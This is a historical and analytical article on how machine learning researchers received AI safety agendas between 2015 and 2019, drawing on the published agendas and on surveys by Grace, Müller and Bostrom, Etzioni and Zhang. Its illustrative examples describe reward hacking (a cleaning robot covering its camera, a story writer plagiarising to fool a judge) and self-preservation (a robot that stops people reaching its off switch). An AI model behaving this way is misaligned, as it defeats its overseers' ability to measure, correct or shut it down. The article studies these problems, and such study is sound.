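# How machine learning researchers received safety research agendas, 2015 to 2019

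## What machine learning researchers were asked to work on

A safety agenda is a published list of research problems whose solution should make artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to cause harm. From 2014 onwards, several groups wrote such lists, largely for researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most of these researchers worked on making systems more accurate or more capable. The groups wanted some of them to work on unintended harm, both from the systems of the day and from much more capable ones that might follow. Surveys, conference programmes, peer reviews, citation counts and public arguments provide evidence of how the field responded between 2015 and 2019.

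### The agendas of 2015 and 2016

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, released an open letter in favour of research on "robust and beneficial" AI. Many of the first signatories were prominent in the field. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, lists Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, along with the president of the learned society AAAI, a research director at Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind. The letter's own page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), shows 11,251 signatures.

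The letter was mildly worded. *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the version printed in AI Magazine, calls such research "both important and timely" and says there are already concrete directions to pursue. Signing it did not commit anyone to a date for human-level AI or to any change in their own work. Some funding accompanied the letter. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reported that Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million for a research programme.

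Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a longer paper that shares the letter's title and first circulated in January 2015, gives examples of the work. Much of the agenda lies outside machine learning. The short-term half covers labour markets, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and then computer science under four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (making sure that a system which meets them does nothing unwanted), security against tampering, and control (making sure that people can still correct a system once it is running). The long-term half uses the same headings for systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues compare this research to home insurance. They argue that a modest investment makes sense as long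 as the chance of such systems is not negligible, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. Some people had already called the agenda "anti-AI", a label that the three reject.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began with problems further from everyday machine learning. Its 2014 agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, dealt with the theory of reasoning and decision-making, such as how an ideal reasoner should judge a mathematical statement that it has no time to prove. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users want.) In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, about future systems that resemble more powerful versions of current ones.

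MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from that year, sets out the second agenda as six problems and eight research directions. One problem concerns an image classifier trained only on pictures of house cats and dogs. Those pictures don't establish whether a wildcat counts as a cat, so a safe system would flag a wildcat picture and ask a person. Another concerns a system that writes stories to be scored by a human judge, and that could, if skilled enough, earn high scores by plagiarizing without the judge noticing. The goal was to learn how to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out large, useful tasks, on the assumption that general AI might arrive within a couple of decades, which MIRI considered plausible but not certain.

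*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was the agenda closest to ordinary machine learning work. It covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and not deliberate misuse. It sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

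| Problem | Where the fault lies | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores most of the surroundings | Knock over a vase because that route is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its camera so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | A proper evaluation costs too much to repeat often | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
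| Safe exploration | Learning by trial includes dangerous trials | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use harsh factory-floor cleaners in an office |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, deliberately left out superintelligence. They thought extreme scenarios could lead to needlessly speculative and imprecise discussion, and they described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They proposed small experiments instead. In one, a simulated agent has to move a block through a room full of vases, arranged differently each time, and the experimenter checks whether it learns to avoid the vases without being told to. In another, the experimenter reveals the reward on a random tenth of the attempts at a simple balancing task and measures how much learning slows down. They expected this kind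 of work to be useful against both near and distant risks. Researchers in formal methods, who prove mathematically that programs meet stated requirements, drew up a parallel agenda for verified AI.

### Misspecified objectives

Several of these problems arise from a misspecified objective, one that leaves out or misstates something the designers care about. The objective is the rule that designers write to score a system's behaviour, and training favours whatever behaviour scores highest. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the score is called the reward.

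Suppose the cleaning robot earns one point for each minute its camera shows no mess. Cleaning the office takes 40 minutes, so a robot that cleans first earns 20 points in an hour, while one that covers its lens at the start earns 60. Training that works perfectly will produce the robot that covers its lens, and more data or a better algorithm would only produce it sooner. Russell and colleagues give a similar case from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to collect as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and collects the same dirt again.

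Rewarding a clean floor would not fix this, because the robot's only information about the floor comes through its sensors. The designers would still be rewarding what the sensors register. Such failures have also occurred in practice. Amodei and colleagues cite an evolutionary search for a circuit that could keep time, which produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer.

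Amodei and colleagues argue that these design mistakes have common causes, which gives a research field something to study beyond individual designers' errors. One cause is that sensors capture only part of the world. Another is that a measure which tracks success in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it when a system optimizes hard for the measure. For example, the amount of bleach a cleaner uses may be a fair guide to the work done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain. Whether common causes would also allow common remedies was an open question in 2016, and they presented most of their suggestions for these problems as preliminary.

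### Russell's argument

Russell had applied the same idea to far more capable systems in November 2014. He was replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had argued that worry about autonomous algorithms distracts from the real danger, which is any physical device that can do harm, whoever or whatever controls it. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, located the danger in the decisions themselves. A shortened version later went to machine learning researchers in a survey, and AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, from a group that studies the future of AI, preserves it. In outline:

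1. The concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means the expected utility of the results, as the machine's own utility function (its objective) scores them. Consciousness plays no part.
2. That utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down.
3. Any sufficiently capable system will tend to preserve itself and to acquire physical and computing resources, because both help it to succeed at its task.
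4. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them (*k* < *n*), will often set the remaining variables to extreme values.
5. If people care about one of those remaining variables, the outcome may be highly undesirable.

MIRI illustrates the third step with a robot that has to get a sandwich into a room. Simply making one succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the failures include cases where somebody switches the robot off. A plan that also stops people from reaching the switch might succeed 99.9999% of the time. A system that ranks plans purely by their probability of success will rank the second plan higher, even though it wasn't designed to fear death. Russell and colleagues call a system without this tendency "corrigible" and list designing such systems as a research problem.

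Two variables are enough for the fourth step. Suppose the cleaning robot has ten minutes in a room and spends *x* minutes scrubbing and *y* minutes moving fragile things out of the way, so *x* + *y* = 10. The objective counts only the scrubbing, so the reward is *x*. The owner cares about both tasks and values the result at *x* × *y*, so the result is worth nothing if the room is left dirty or the fragile things get broken.

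| Scrubbing (*x*) | Care (*y*) | Reward (*x*) | Value to the owner (*x* × *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The reward peaks at *x* = 10, which forces *y* to zero, its lowest value. This happens because the objective omits care, which takes up minutes that could be spent scrubbing. The table also shows why Russell is concerned about capable systems in particular. A weak system that gets only from the first row to the second leaves the owner better off, and its designers see reward and satisfaction rise together. Beyond the second row, every gain in reward makes the owner worse off.

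The fourth step needs the word "often" because a neglected variable is pushed to an extreme only when it competes with the objective for something scarce. If moving the china took no time away from scrubbing, every value of *y* would earn the same reward, and optimisation would not push it towards zero. The third step makes such competition likely, since a system that benefits from almost any extra resource will find uses for things that people value for other reasons.

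A critic can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that future systems will maximise anything so single-mindedly. MIRI hoped to weaken that premise through research on "mild optimization", which concerns systems that stop searching once they have a good enough plan. A critic can also accept the whole argument but see no hurry, because it includes no timeline. Russell makes a separate case for starting early in a set of lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. He grants that few AI researchers think superintelligence is imminent, then recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. He ends by calling on the whole discipline to treat work on control as an intrinsic part of AI, as containment is part of fusion research.

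### How the field judges work

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, whereas other sciences rely on journals. The three leading conferences are NIPS (NeurIPS since 2018), ICML and ICLR. Papers in the main track have passed full peer review. Several researchers score and comment on each submission, usually without knowing who wrote it, and more senior researchers then make the decision, rejecting most submissions. Main-track papers count most in hiring and promotion, so a doctoral student takes a risk by choosing a topic that reviewers may not recognise as machine learning.

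A workshop is a one-day meeting attached to a conference, with its own organisers and lighter review, where people with a new interest can meet and show unfinished work. A workshop programme is therefore good evidence that some group cares about a topic, but weak evidence of what everyone else at the conference thinks. Researchers post preprints online without any review, usually on the server arXiv, and others in the field read and cite them freely. "Concrete Problems" reached its audience this way. A later author may cite a work to acknowledge a debt, to criticise it or to give background in an introduction, and a raw citation count does not distinguish these reasons.

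### Four meanings of reception

Researchers who "received" an agenda well may have agreed that the problem was real, wanted more work on it, published such work, or done it themselves. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Agreeing with an agenda takes the least effort, and the signatures on the open letter show little more than agreement. Some came from people outside the field, such as Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Researchers can also agree that a problem matters without wanting more work on it, because they give other problems priority. In the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), most respondents thought that Russell's argument pointed at a problem of at least moderate importance, but most also rated work on it at that time as less valuable than work on other problems in the field.

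Publication depends on a few reviewers for each paper, and they judge the method as well as the topic. A reviewer may accept a paper on safe exploration for its algorithm and have no opinion about AI accidents. Counts of papers and authors are the best evidence of who did the work, but they don't show why people did it. Amodei and colleagues noted that safe exploration already had a sizable literature, whereas side effects and reward hacking had much less. Researchers might therefore have written a 2018 paper on safe exploration even if there had been no safety agenda.

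## The 2016 survey of conference authors

People chose whether to sign the 2015 open letter, so its signatures don't show what the rest of the field thought. Grace and colleagues instead surveyed a defined group. They emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, roughly the audience the safety agendas were written for, and 352 (21%) responded. Of the respondents, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry (a few evidently did both), and they came from 43 countries.

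The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June, so most of the answers show what researchers thought before this agenda, the closest to their own work, had reached them. The survey is therefore a baseline for the following years, but it can't show how researchers judged that paper.

### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues did not want people's opinions about AI risk to affect whether they took part. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, recalls that the invitation gave the topic as "progress in the field" and offered $250 to every tenth person who finished. The organisers promised confidentiality and kept the survey to about 12 minutes, partly by giving each person a random selection of the questions. They developed the questions by interviewing machine learning researchers.

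Respondents went through seven pages. On the first, most of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Later pages covered the pace of progress after HLMI, its long-run effect on humanity, the causes of recent progress, and when AI might be able to do specific tasks such as folding laundry. The safety questions were on the sixth page.

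That page appears to have had two versions, based on the questionnaire printout that AI Impacts published. One contained the shortened form of Russell's argument, which closes by comparing the problem to King Midas and the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Respondents then judged whether the argument "points at an important problem", how valuable it was to work on that problem "today, compared to other problems in AI", and how hard the problem was compared to those others. The other version contained a definition of AI safety research and one question, about how much society should prioritise such research relative to the current level. The printout omits some of the rules that assigned people to questions, but most respondents probably saw only one version, so mostly different people would have judged Russell's argument and society's priorities.

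### The answers on safety

| Question | Lowest answer | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem: 11% | Not an important problem: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Very important: 34% | Among the most important in the field: 5% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems? | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | As valuable: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
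| How hard is it, compared with other problems? | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |
| What priority should society give safety research, relative to the current level? | Much lower: 5% | Lower: 6% | About the same: 41% | Higher: 35% | Much higher: 12% |

In the first row, a total of 70% of respondents saw a problem of at least moderate importance. Grace and colleagues label the fourth answer "an important problem" in their paper, but respondents saw it worded as "a very important problem". So 39% rated the problem very important or higher, which is a stronger result than the paper's label suggests.

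The published figures for society's priorities differ slightly, but in all three versions just under half of the respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, about four times as many as wanted it to have less. Grace and colleagues report 48% for more and 12% for less in the text of their paper, while the answers in their table add up to 47% and 11%. Rounding could explain both differences, since 35.3% and 12.4%, for example, would round to 35% and 12% separately but to 48% together. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which repeats the 2016 results for comparison with a later survey, gives 5%, 8%, 38%, 35% and 14%, or 49% for more and 13% for less. Its middle figure differs from the earlier one by three points, which is too much for rounding and suggests that somebody cleaned the data differently or counted a different set of respondents.

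For another question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The medians were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They add up to only 80% because the median for each outcome is a different person's answer. AI Impacts gives the averages as 27%, 30%, 20%, 14% and 9%, which add up to 100%. The average for the worst outcome is higher than the median because a minority of respondents thought it much more likely than 5%.

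A 5% chance of something like extinction is a striking figure for a field to give for its own ultimate goal, but it is weak evidence of agreement with Russell's argument, because respondents did not have to explain how a terrible outcome would happen. A researcher who feared AI weapons in the hands of a dictator could give the same number as one who feared a misspecified objective. Grace also points out that people who expect disaster may not support safety research, since they may think the situation is hopeless. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the main results page, allows that the 5% could be a misuse of small probabilities.

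### How many people answered each question

Grace and colleagues do not report how many people answered the safety questions. The number must be well below the reported total of 352 respondents, because only a random selection of them received these questions. The outcome question, which apparently went to everyone, had 355 answers, and it is unclear why this is three more than the reported total. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists totals between 97 and 259 for other questions from 2016.

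The published figures allow a rough estimate. On the fifth page each person received four tasks out of 32 and estimated when AI could do them. The tasks drew about 1,200 sets of estimates in total, so roughly 300 people must have got that far. If the sixth page split them evenly, about 150 people saw each version. The odd 1.4% in the table points to a similar number. Two people out of any total between 138 and 148 would produce it. (So would three out of 207 to 222, or one out of 69 to 74, but these fit the rest of the evidence less well.)

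With about 145 respondents, chance alone could move a share near 50% by about eight percentage points in either direction. The 70% and 63% shares are safely majorities of the people who might have responded. The survey is not precise enough to show whether slightly more or slightly fewer than half wanted society to prioritise safety research more, and the differences between 47%, 48% and 49% are too small to matter.

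### Important, but less valuable to work on

While 70% of respondents saw at least a moderately important problem, 63% thought that work on it was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in AI. Both questions were on the same page, so the same people answered them, apart from a few who skipped one. Even if all of the 30% who saw no important problem also rated the work as less valuable, another 33% of respondents must have rated the problem as important and the work as less valuable. As many as 63% may have held both views.

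The same reasoning gives much looser limits for the people who took the problem most seriously:

| Respondents who rated the problem | Share of all respondents | Fewest who can also have rated the work less valuable | Most who can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | 70% | 33% | 63% |
| Very important or higher | 39% | 2% | 39% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 0% | 5% |

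The second row affects how strange the result is. Nearly everyone who called the problem very important may also have thought it deserved as much work as other problems, and the "less valuable" answers may have come from people who called it moderately important or unimportant. Then there would be little to explain. It is equally possible that everybody who called it very important thought other work should come first. A cross-tabulation of the two answers would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

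The form of the questions probably explains part of the gap. Respondents judged importance on its own, with three grades of "yes" and two of "no", but they judged value against other problems in AI. A researcher who considers a hundred problems in the field important and ranks this one seventieth would truthfully answer that it is important but less valuable to work on than other problems. Only the top grade of importance involved a comparison with the field, and 5% chose it.

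The word "today" suggests another explanation. Russell's argument is about highly advanced AI, and a researcher who expects such systems to be many decades away may want to leave the problem to people who will know what the systems look like. In a blog post that September, Grace (2017) reported the impression that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about things decades before they are likely to happen. If this were the main reason, respondents who expected HLMI soon should have rated present work more highly than those who expected it late. Grace and colleagues had asked about both, but their paper does not compare the answers.

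Difficulty could also have put people off, since work on an important problem has little value if it makes no progress. But only 33% of respondents thought the problem harder than others in AI. Even if all of them also rated work on it as less valuable, another 30% of respondents gave that rating without thinking the problem unusually hard. Difficulty in this sense therefore leaves nearly half of the "less valuable" answers unexplained. A problem of ordinary difficulty may still offer nowhere to start, but the survey did not ask about that.

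Some respondents may have expected ordinary research to solve the problem, because companies can't sell systems that do the wrong thing. Others may have thought that enough people were already working on it. Either belief would fit the answers, but the survey had no question that would reveal whether respondents held it.

A less flattering explanation is that people can accept an argument without letting it affect their priorities. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander proposed this on the blog Slate Star Codex in June 2017, after first giving the charitable reading that researchers thought there was little point in working on the problem yet. He compared them to people who agree that the poor need food more than they need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries because giving the money away would be a lot of work and look odd. A doctoral student choosing a topic in 2016 had practical reasons to behave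 like this, given how conferences and hiring committees judged work. But the survey question was about the value of the work, not the respondent's own plans, so a student who avoided the work only to protect a career could still have rated it highly.

### What the questions left unclear

Respondents could read "valuable" as valuable to science, to society or to the person doing the work, and "other problems in AI" as typical problems, the most urgent ones or their own. A speech recognition expert who compared Russell's problem with speech recognition was answering a different question from one who compared it with the average NIPS paper.

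It is also unclear what "this problem" refers to. The introduction to the excerpt mentions risk from highly advanced AI, but the fourth step of the argument, on neglected variables, applies to any optimiser. Researchers who had watched a simple program exploit a badly written reward might have called the problem very important with only such programs in mind. They would then have agreed with most of what "Concrete Problems" was about to claim without having any particular view on superintelligence.

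The other version of the page defined AI safety research very broadly, as any AI-related research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than improve their capabilities. Its four examples were making algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification for AI, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. A respondent could want more work on interpretability or policy and still dismiss research on existential risks. None of the examples mentioned misspecified objectives. The 47% therefore doesn't show support for any particular agenda, especially not MIRI's.

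Respondents also had to compare their preferred level of priority with the current one, which many of them may not have known. "About the same", the most common answer at 41%, could have come from people who thought the current effort was right or from people who had no idea what it was. The question was also about society, whereas the question on Russell's problem was about work in AI, and a machine learning researcher could say that society should do more without having to do anything differently. Very little work of this kind existed in 2016, so a person could want it to double and still think that most other topics deserved more effort.

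Question order may also have affected the answers. Everyone who reached the safety questions had already assigned probabilities to outcomes that included human extinction, which may have made Russell's argument seem more serious or the whole survey seem far-fetched. Russell's name at the top of the excerpt probably helped his argument. Elsewhere in the survey, a change of wording moved forecasts by decades, and Grace and colleagues dealt with this by asking about dates in several ways. They used only one wording for each safety question in 2016, so nobody can tell how sensitive those answers were to wording.

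### The people who did not answer

Nearly 1,300 of the authors did not respond, and the results would suffer from non-response bias if their views differed from those of the respondents. To look for signs of this bias, Grace and colleagues collected public information about 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 non-respondents from sources such as academic websites and Google Scholar.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
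|---|---|---|
| Average number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |

Grace and colleagues call the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin small, and conclude that they can rule out a large bias from these characteristics. This is fair for country of origin, where chance could easily produce gaps of that size, but harder to accept for the other three. Non-respondents averaged 65% more citations and two and a half more years in the field. A few highly cited researchers can distort the average, but the gap remains on a logarithmic scale, which reduces their influence. On that scale, the typical respondent had about 365 citations and the typical non-respondent about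 600. The paper's own tests show that chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in citations, seniority and gender. The survey under-represented established researchers, who sit on programme committees and supervise students.

This would bias the safety answers only if established researchers held different opinions about safety. Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, but they report no similar check for the safety questions. Opinions could differ in either direction, because a senior researcher with a long-standing programme might see less value in a new topic but would also risk less by taking it up.

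Of the 352 respondents, 70% saw an important problem. The share among all 1,634 authors would fall below half only if fewer than about 45% of the non-respondents agreed, a gap of 25 points between two groups that received the same vague invitation. Similarly, 63% of respondents rated present work as less valuable, and that majority would disappear only if the figure among non-respondents were below about 46%, a gap of 17 points. Gaps this large are possible, but a difference of two or three years in seniority is unlikely to produce them on its own.

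Some people also left partway through. Grace reports that three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey got as far as the outcome question on the third page. That question received 355 answers, so about 470 people must have agreed to take the survey, and some 120 left during the first two pages, which were about HLMI and runaway technological progress. Judging by the task estimates, another 50 or so had left by the end of the fifth page. A researcher who thought such questions were science fiction had a good reason to stop there, and would never have reached the safety questions. Drop-out appears to have been higher in 2016 than in a 2023 survey, in which 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace later cited the 2023 figure in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods to argue that drop-out could barely have affected the results.

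The organisers' connections are another possible source of bias. The last page of the questionnaire listed Grace and her co-author John Salvatier under MIRI, which had written two of the agendas. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, was among the funders. Critics later emphasised such ties. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Grace conceded that it was hard to head off the complaint that she and her colleagues belong to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes.

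These ties could have affected who responded only if people recognised the organisers from the invitation. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with various logos, including Oxford's and MIRI's, and others with no logo, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment. The 2016 answers provide better evidence against a large bias. Only 8% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, while 33% had thought about it a little or very little. Even if the whole 8% were AI safety enthusiasts who said yes to Russell's argument, excluding them would lower the share who saw an important problem from 70% to 67%.

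### Two readings of the same numbers

By Grace's account, the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research later published it. Many people therefore learned of the results through summaries. In her own summary, on the AI Impacts results page, Grace writes that both the premises and the conclusions of arguments for AI safety have "broad support" among machine learning researchers. She cites as evidence the two thirds who thought Russell's problem at least moderately important, the third who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems, and the nearly half who wanted more safety research. She adds that it had been hard to tell whether the well-known people who voiced concern were a loud minority or had many colleagues who silently agreed.

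Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, read the same table more sceptically. He put agreement with the arguments at "large-minorities-to-small-majorities" and thought that only a very small minority saw the problem as an emergency. But he granted that anyone who claimed real AI researchers don't believe in safety research was now "just empirically wrong".

Alexander also tried to measure how far researchers' priorities lagged behind their beliefs. He multiplied the share of respondents who, on his reading, saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years (half), the share who thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not (about 40%), and the share who accepted Russell's point (70%). This gave an estimate of about 14% who held all three beliefs, well above the 5% who placed the problem among the most important in the field. The multiplication assumes that the three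 beliefs are unrelated, and Alexander himself called it naive. Without that assumption, the share could be anything from 0% to 40%, so the comparison with 5% shows very little.

His overall reading still fits the answers better than Grace's. "Broad support" reasonably describes the response to Russell's premises, and the survey is good evidence that concern extended well beyond the people who had signed letters. But the conclusion that mattered for the agendas was that machine learning researchers should take up these problems now. On that question, most of the third whom Grace counts as supporters chose "as valuable as other problems", and only 8% of all respondents thought the work was more valuable.

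## Other surveys and how the question changed the answer

Researchers have polled each other about the dangers of AI since at least 1972, when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, questioned 67 computer scientists. About half of those who answered thought the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs was negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Later surveys sampled very different groups, and few included questions about research priorities. Some of the figures that writers quoted as evidence that experts were or weren't worried came from questions about other topics.

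### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, before the safety agendas came out, the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, which gave quite different answers (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is an easier standard than the one in the 2016 survey. As in that survey, respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects. The percentages below are averages.

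| Group | Replies | Bad on balance | Extremely bad | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% | 21% |
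| All | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% | 31% |

The paper's abstract gives only the combined result, a chance of "about one in three" that things turn out badly. That figure depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from the first two groups, who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Without those groups, the average falls to about 20%.

Müller and Bostrom attribute the gap to a difference between theoretical and technical people. This doesn't quite fit, since they also write that the vast majority of the second group did technical work. Interest in the subject may explain the gap better, as people who travel to a conference on general AI have usually decided that it is worth thinking about. The invitation would have strengthened this effect. In it, Müller and Bostrom said they would use the results in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*,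 and asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, but nine out of ten members of the Greek association did not reply.

The most cited authors are the most useful group for judging the field because they were senior and older than the average academic, like the people the 2016 survey under-represented. On average, they gave bad outcomes a 21% chance, compared with 23% among the conference authors surveyed in 2016. The group had only 29 people, and the surveys used different definitions, but there is no sign here that established researchers were much less worried than junior ones.

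None of this shows what respondents thought of safety research, because the questionnaire didn't mention it.

### Etzioni's poll and the dispute over it

Bostrom's book appeared in 2014 and cited these results. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that they misrepresented the field and arranged a poll of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the learned society AAAI sent it in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, a title for people with significant contributions to AI, usually over ten years or more. The poll was anonymous and had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied:

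| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By this reasoning, 92.5% of the Fellows saw nothing to worry about.

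Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected mainly that Etzioni had asked experts only when superintelligence would arrive, and had inferred from their answers that they saw no threat. Russell was himself one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted his answer as evidence that experts saw no danger. Bostrom's answer would have been counted the same way, since he had written that the dates in his own surveys put too little weight on late arrival. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally well have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

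Dafoe and Russell also denied that the two sets of results conflicted. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI, so most people with such views would naturally pick Etzioni's third answer. Bostrom had also asked about harm, and by their count, more than half of the most cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was bad on balance or worse. They accused Etzioni of personally attacking Bostrom, whose case for early work did not rest on any forecast that superintelligence was near.

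Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was short and friendly. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data and that his article had offered some "unique" data. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He did not address the objection that his data were about dates. He also told Inverse, an online magazine, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a time frame of 50 to 100 years, which is hard to reconcile with his article's headline.

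Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, and the 2016 survey of conference authors supports them. Its combined forecast, as Grace and colleagues now report it, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, which was 45 years away at the time. Most respondents would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" for superintelligence as well, yet 70% of those who read Russell's argument thought it pointed at an important problem. Dafoe co-authored that survey, but its results came out only the following year. Dafoe and Russell's own evidence was weaker than it sounded, because "more than half" of 29 people can mean 15, and an outcome that is bad on balance need not involve a loss of control over machines.

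Forecasts of dates are also unusually sensitive to how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when HLMI, which covers every task, would arrive, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same.

A quarter of the senior researchers in Etzioni's poll answered "never", apparently meaning that superintelligence would not happen at all. That view gave them a good reason to dismiss the long-term half of the 2015 research priorities, but not "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which appeared three months after the poll and did not depend on superintelligence.

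### The 2019 survey

The best evidence from the end of the period comes from a survey conducted in September and October 2019 and reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). The researchers contacted 3,030 people, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Most were invited on the basis of papers at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018. Another group had published there in 2015 and taken part in the 2016 survey. Respondents were again somewhat junior, with doctoral students making up 33% of them, compared with 20% of a sample of non-respondents.

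Of the 284 respondents who received the questions on safety, 68% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, up from 47% in 2016.

| Priority for safety research, relative to the current level | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 1% |
| Less | 6% | 4% |
| About the same | 41% | 24% |
| More | 35% | 38% |
| Much more | 12% | 30% |
| I don't know | – | 3% |

The share who wanted "much more" rose from about one in eight to nearly one in three, while the share who wanted "more" hardly changed. The combined share rose by 21 points, which is too much to be chance. Even if only about 145 people answered the question in 2016, random variation would explain a difference of only about ten points.

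But the two groups had read different definitions. The 2016 definition excluded work aimed mainly at better capabilities, and its examples included existential risks. After consulting safety researchers, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the definition to cover research that makes AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what the operator intends. Their examples were making algorithms interpretable, ensuring that systems can handle distributional shifts or adversarial inputs (data altered to fool them), and ensuring that behaviour matches the operator's true intentions.

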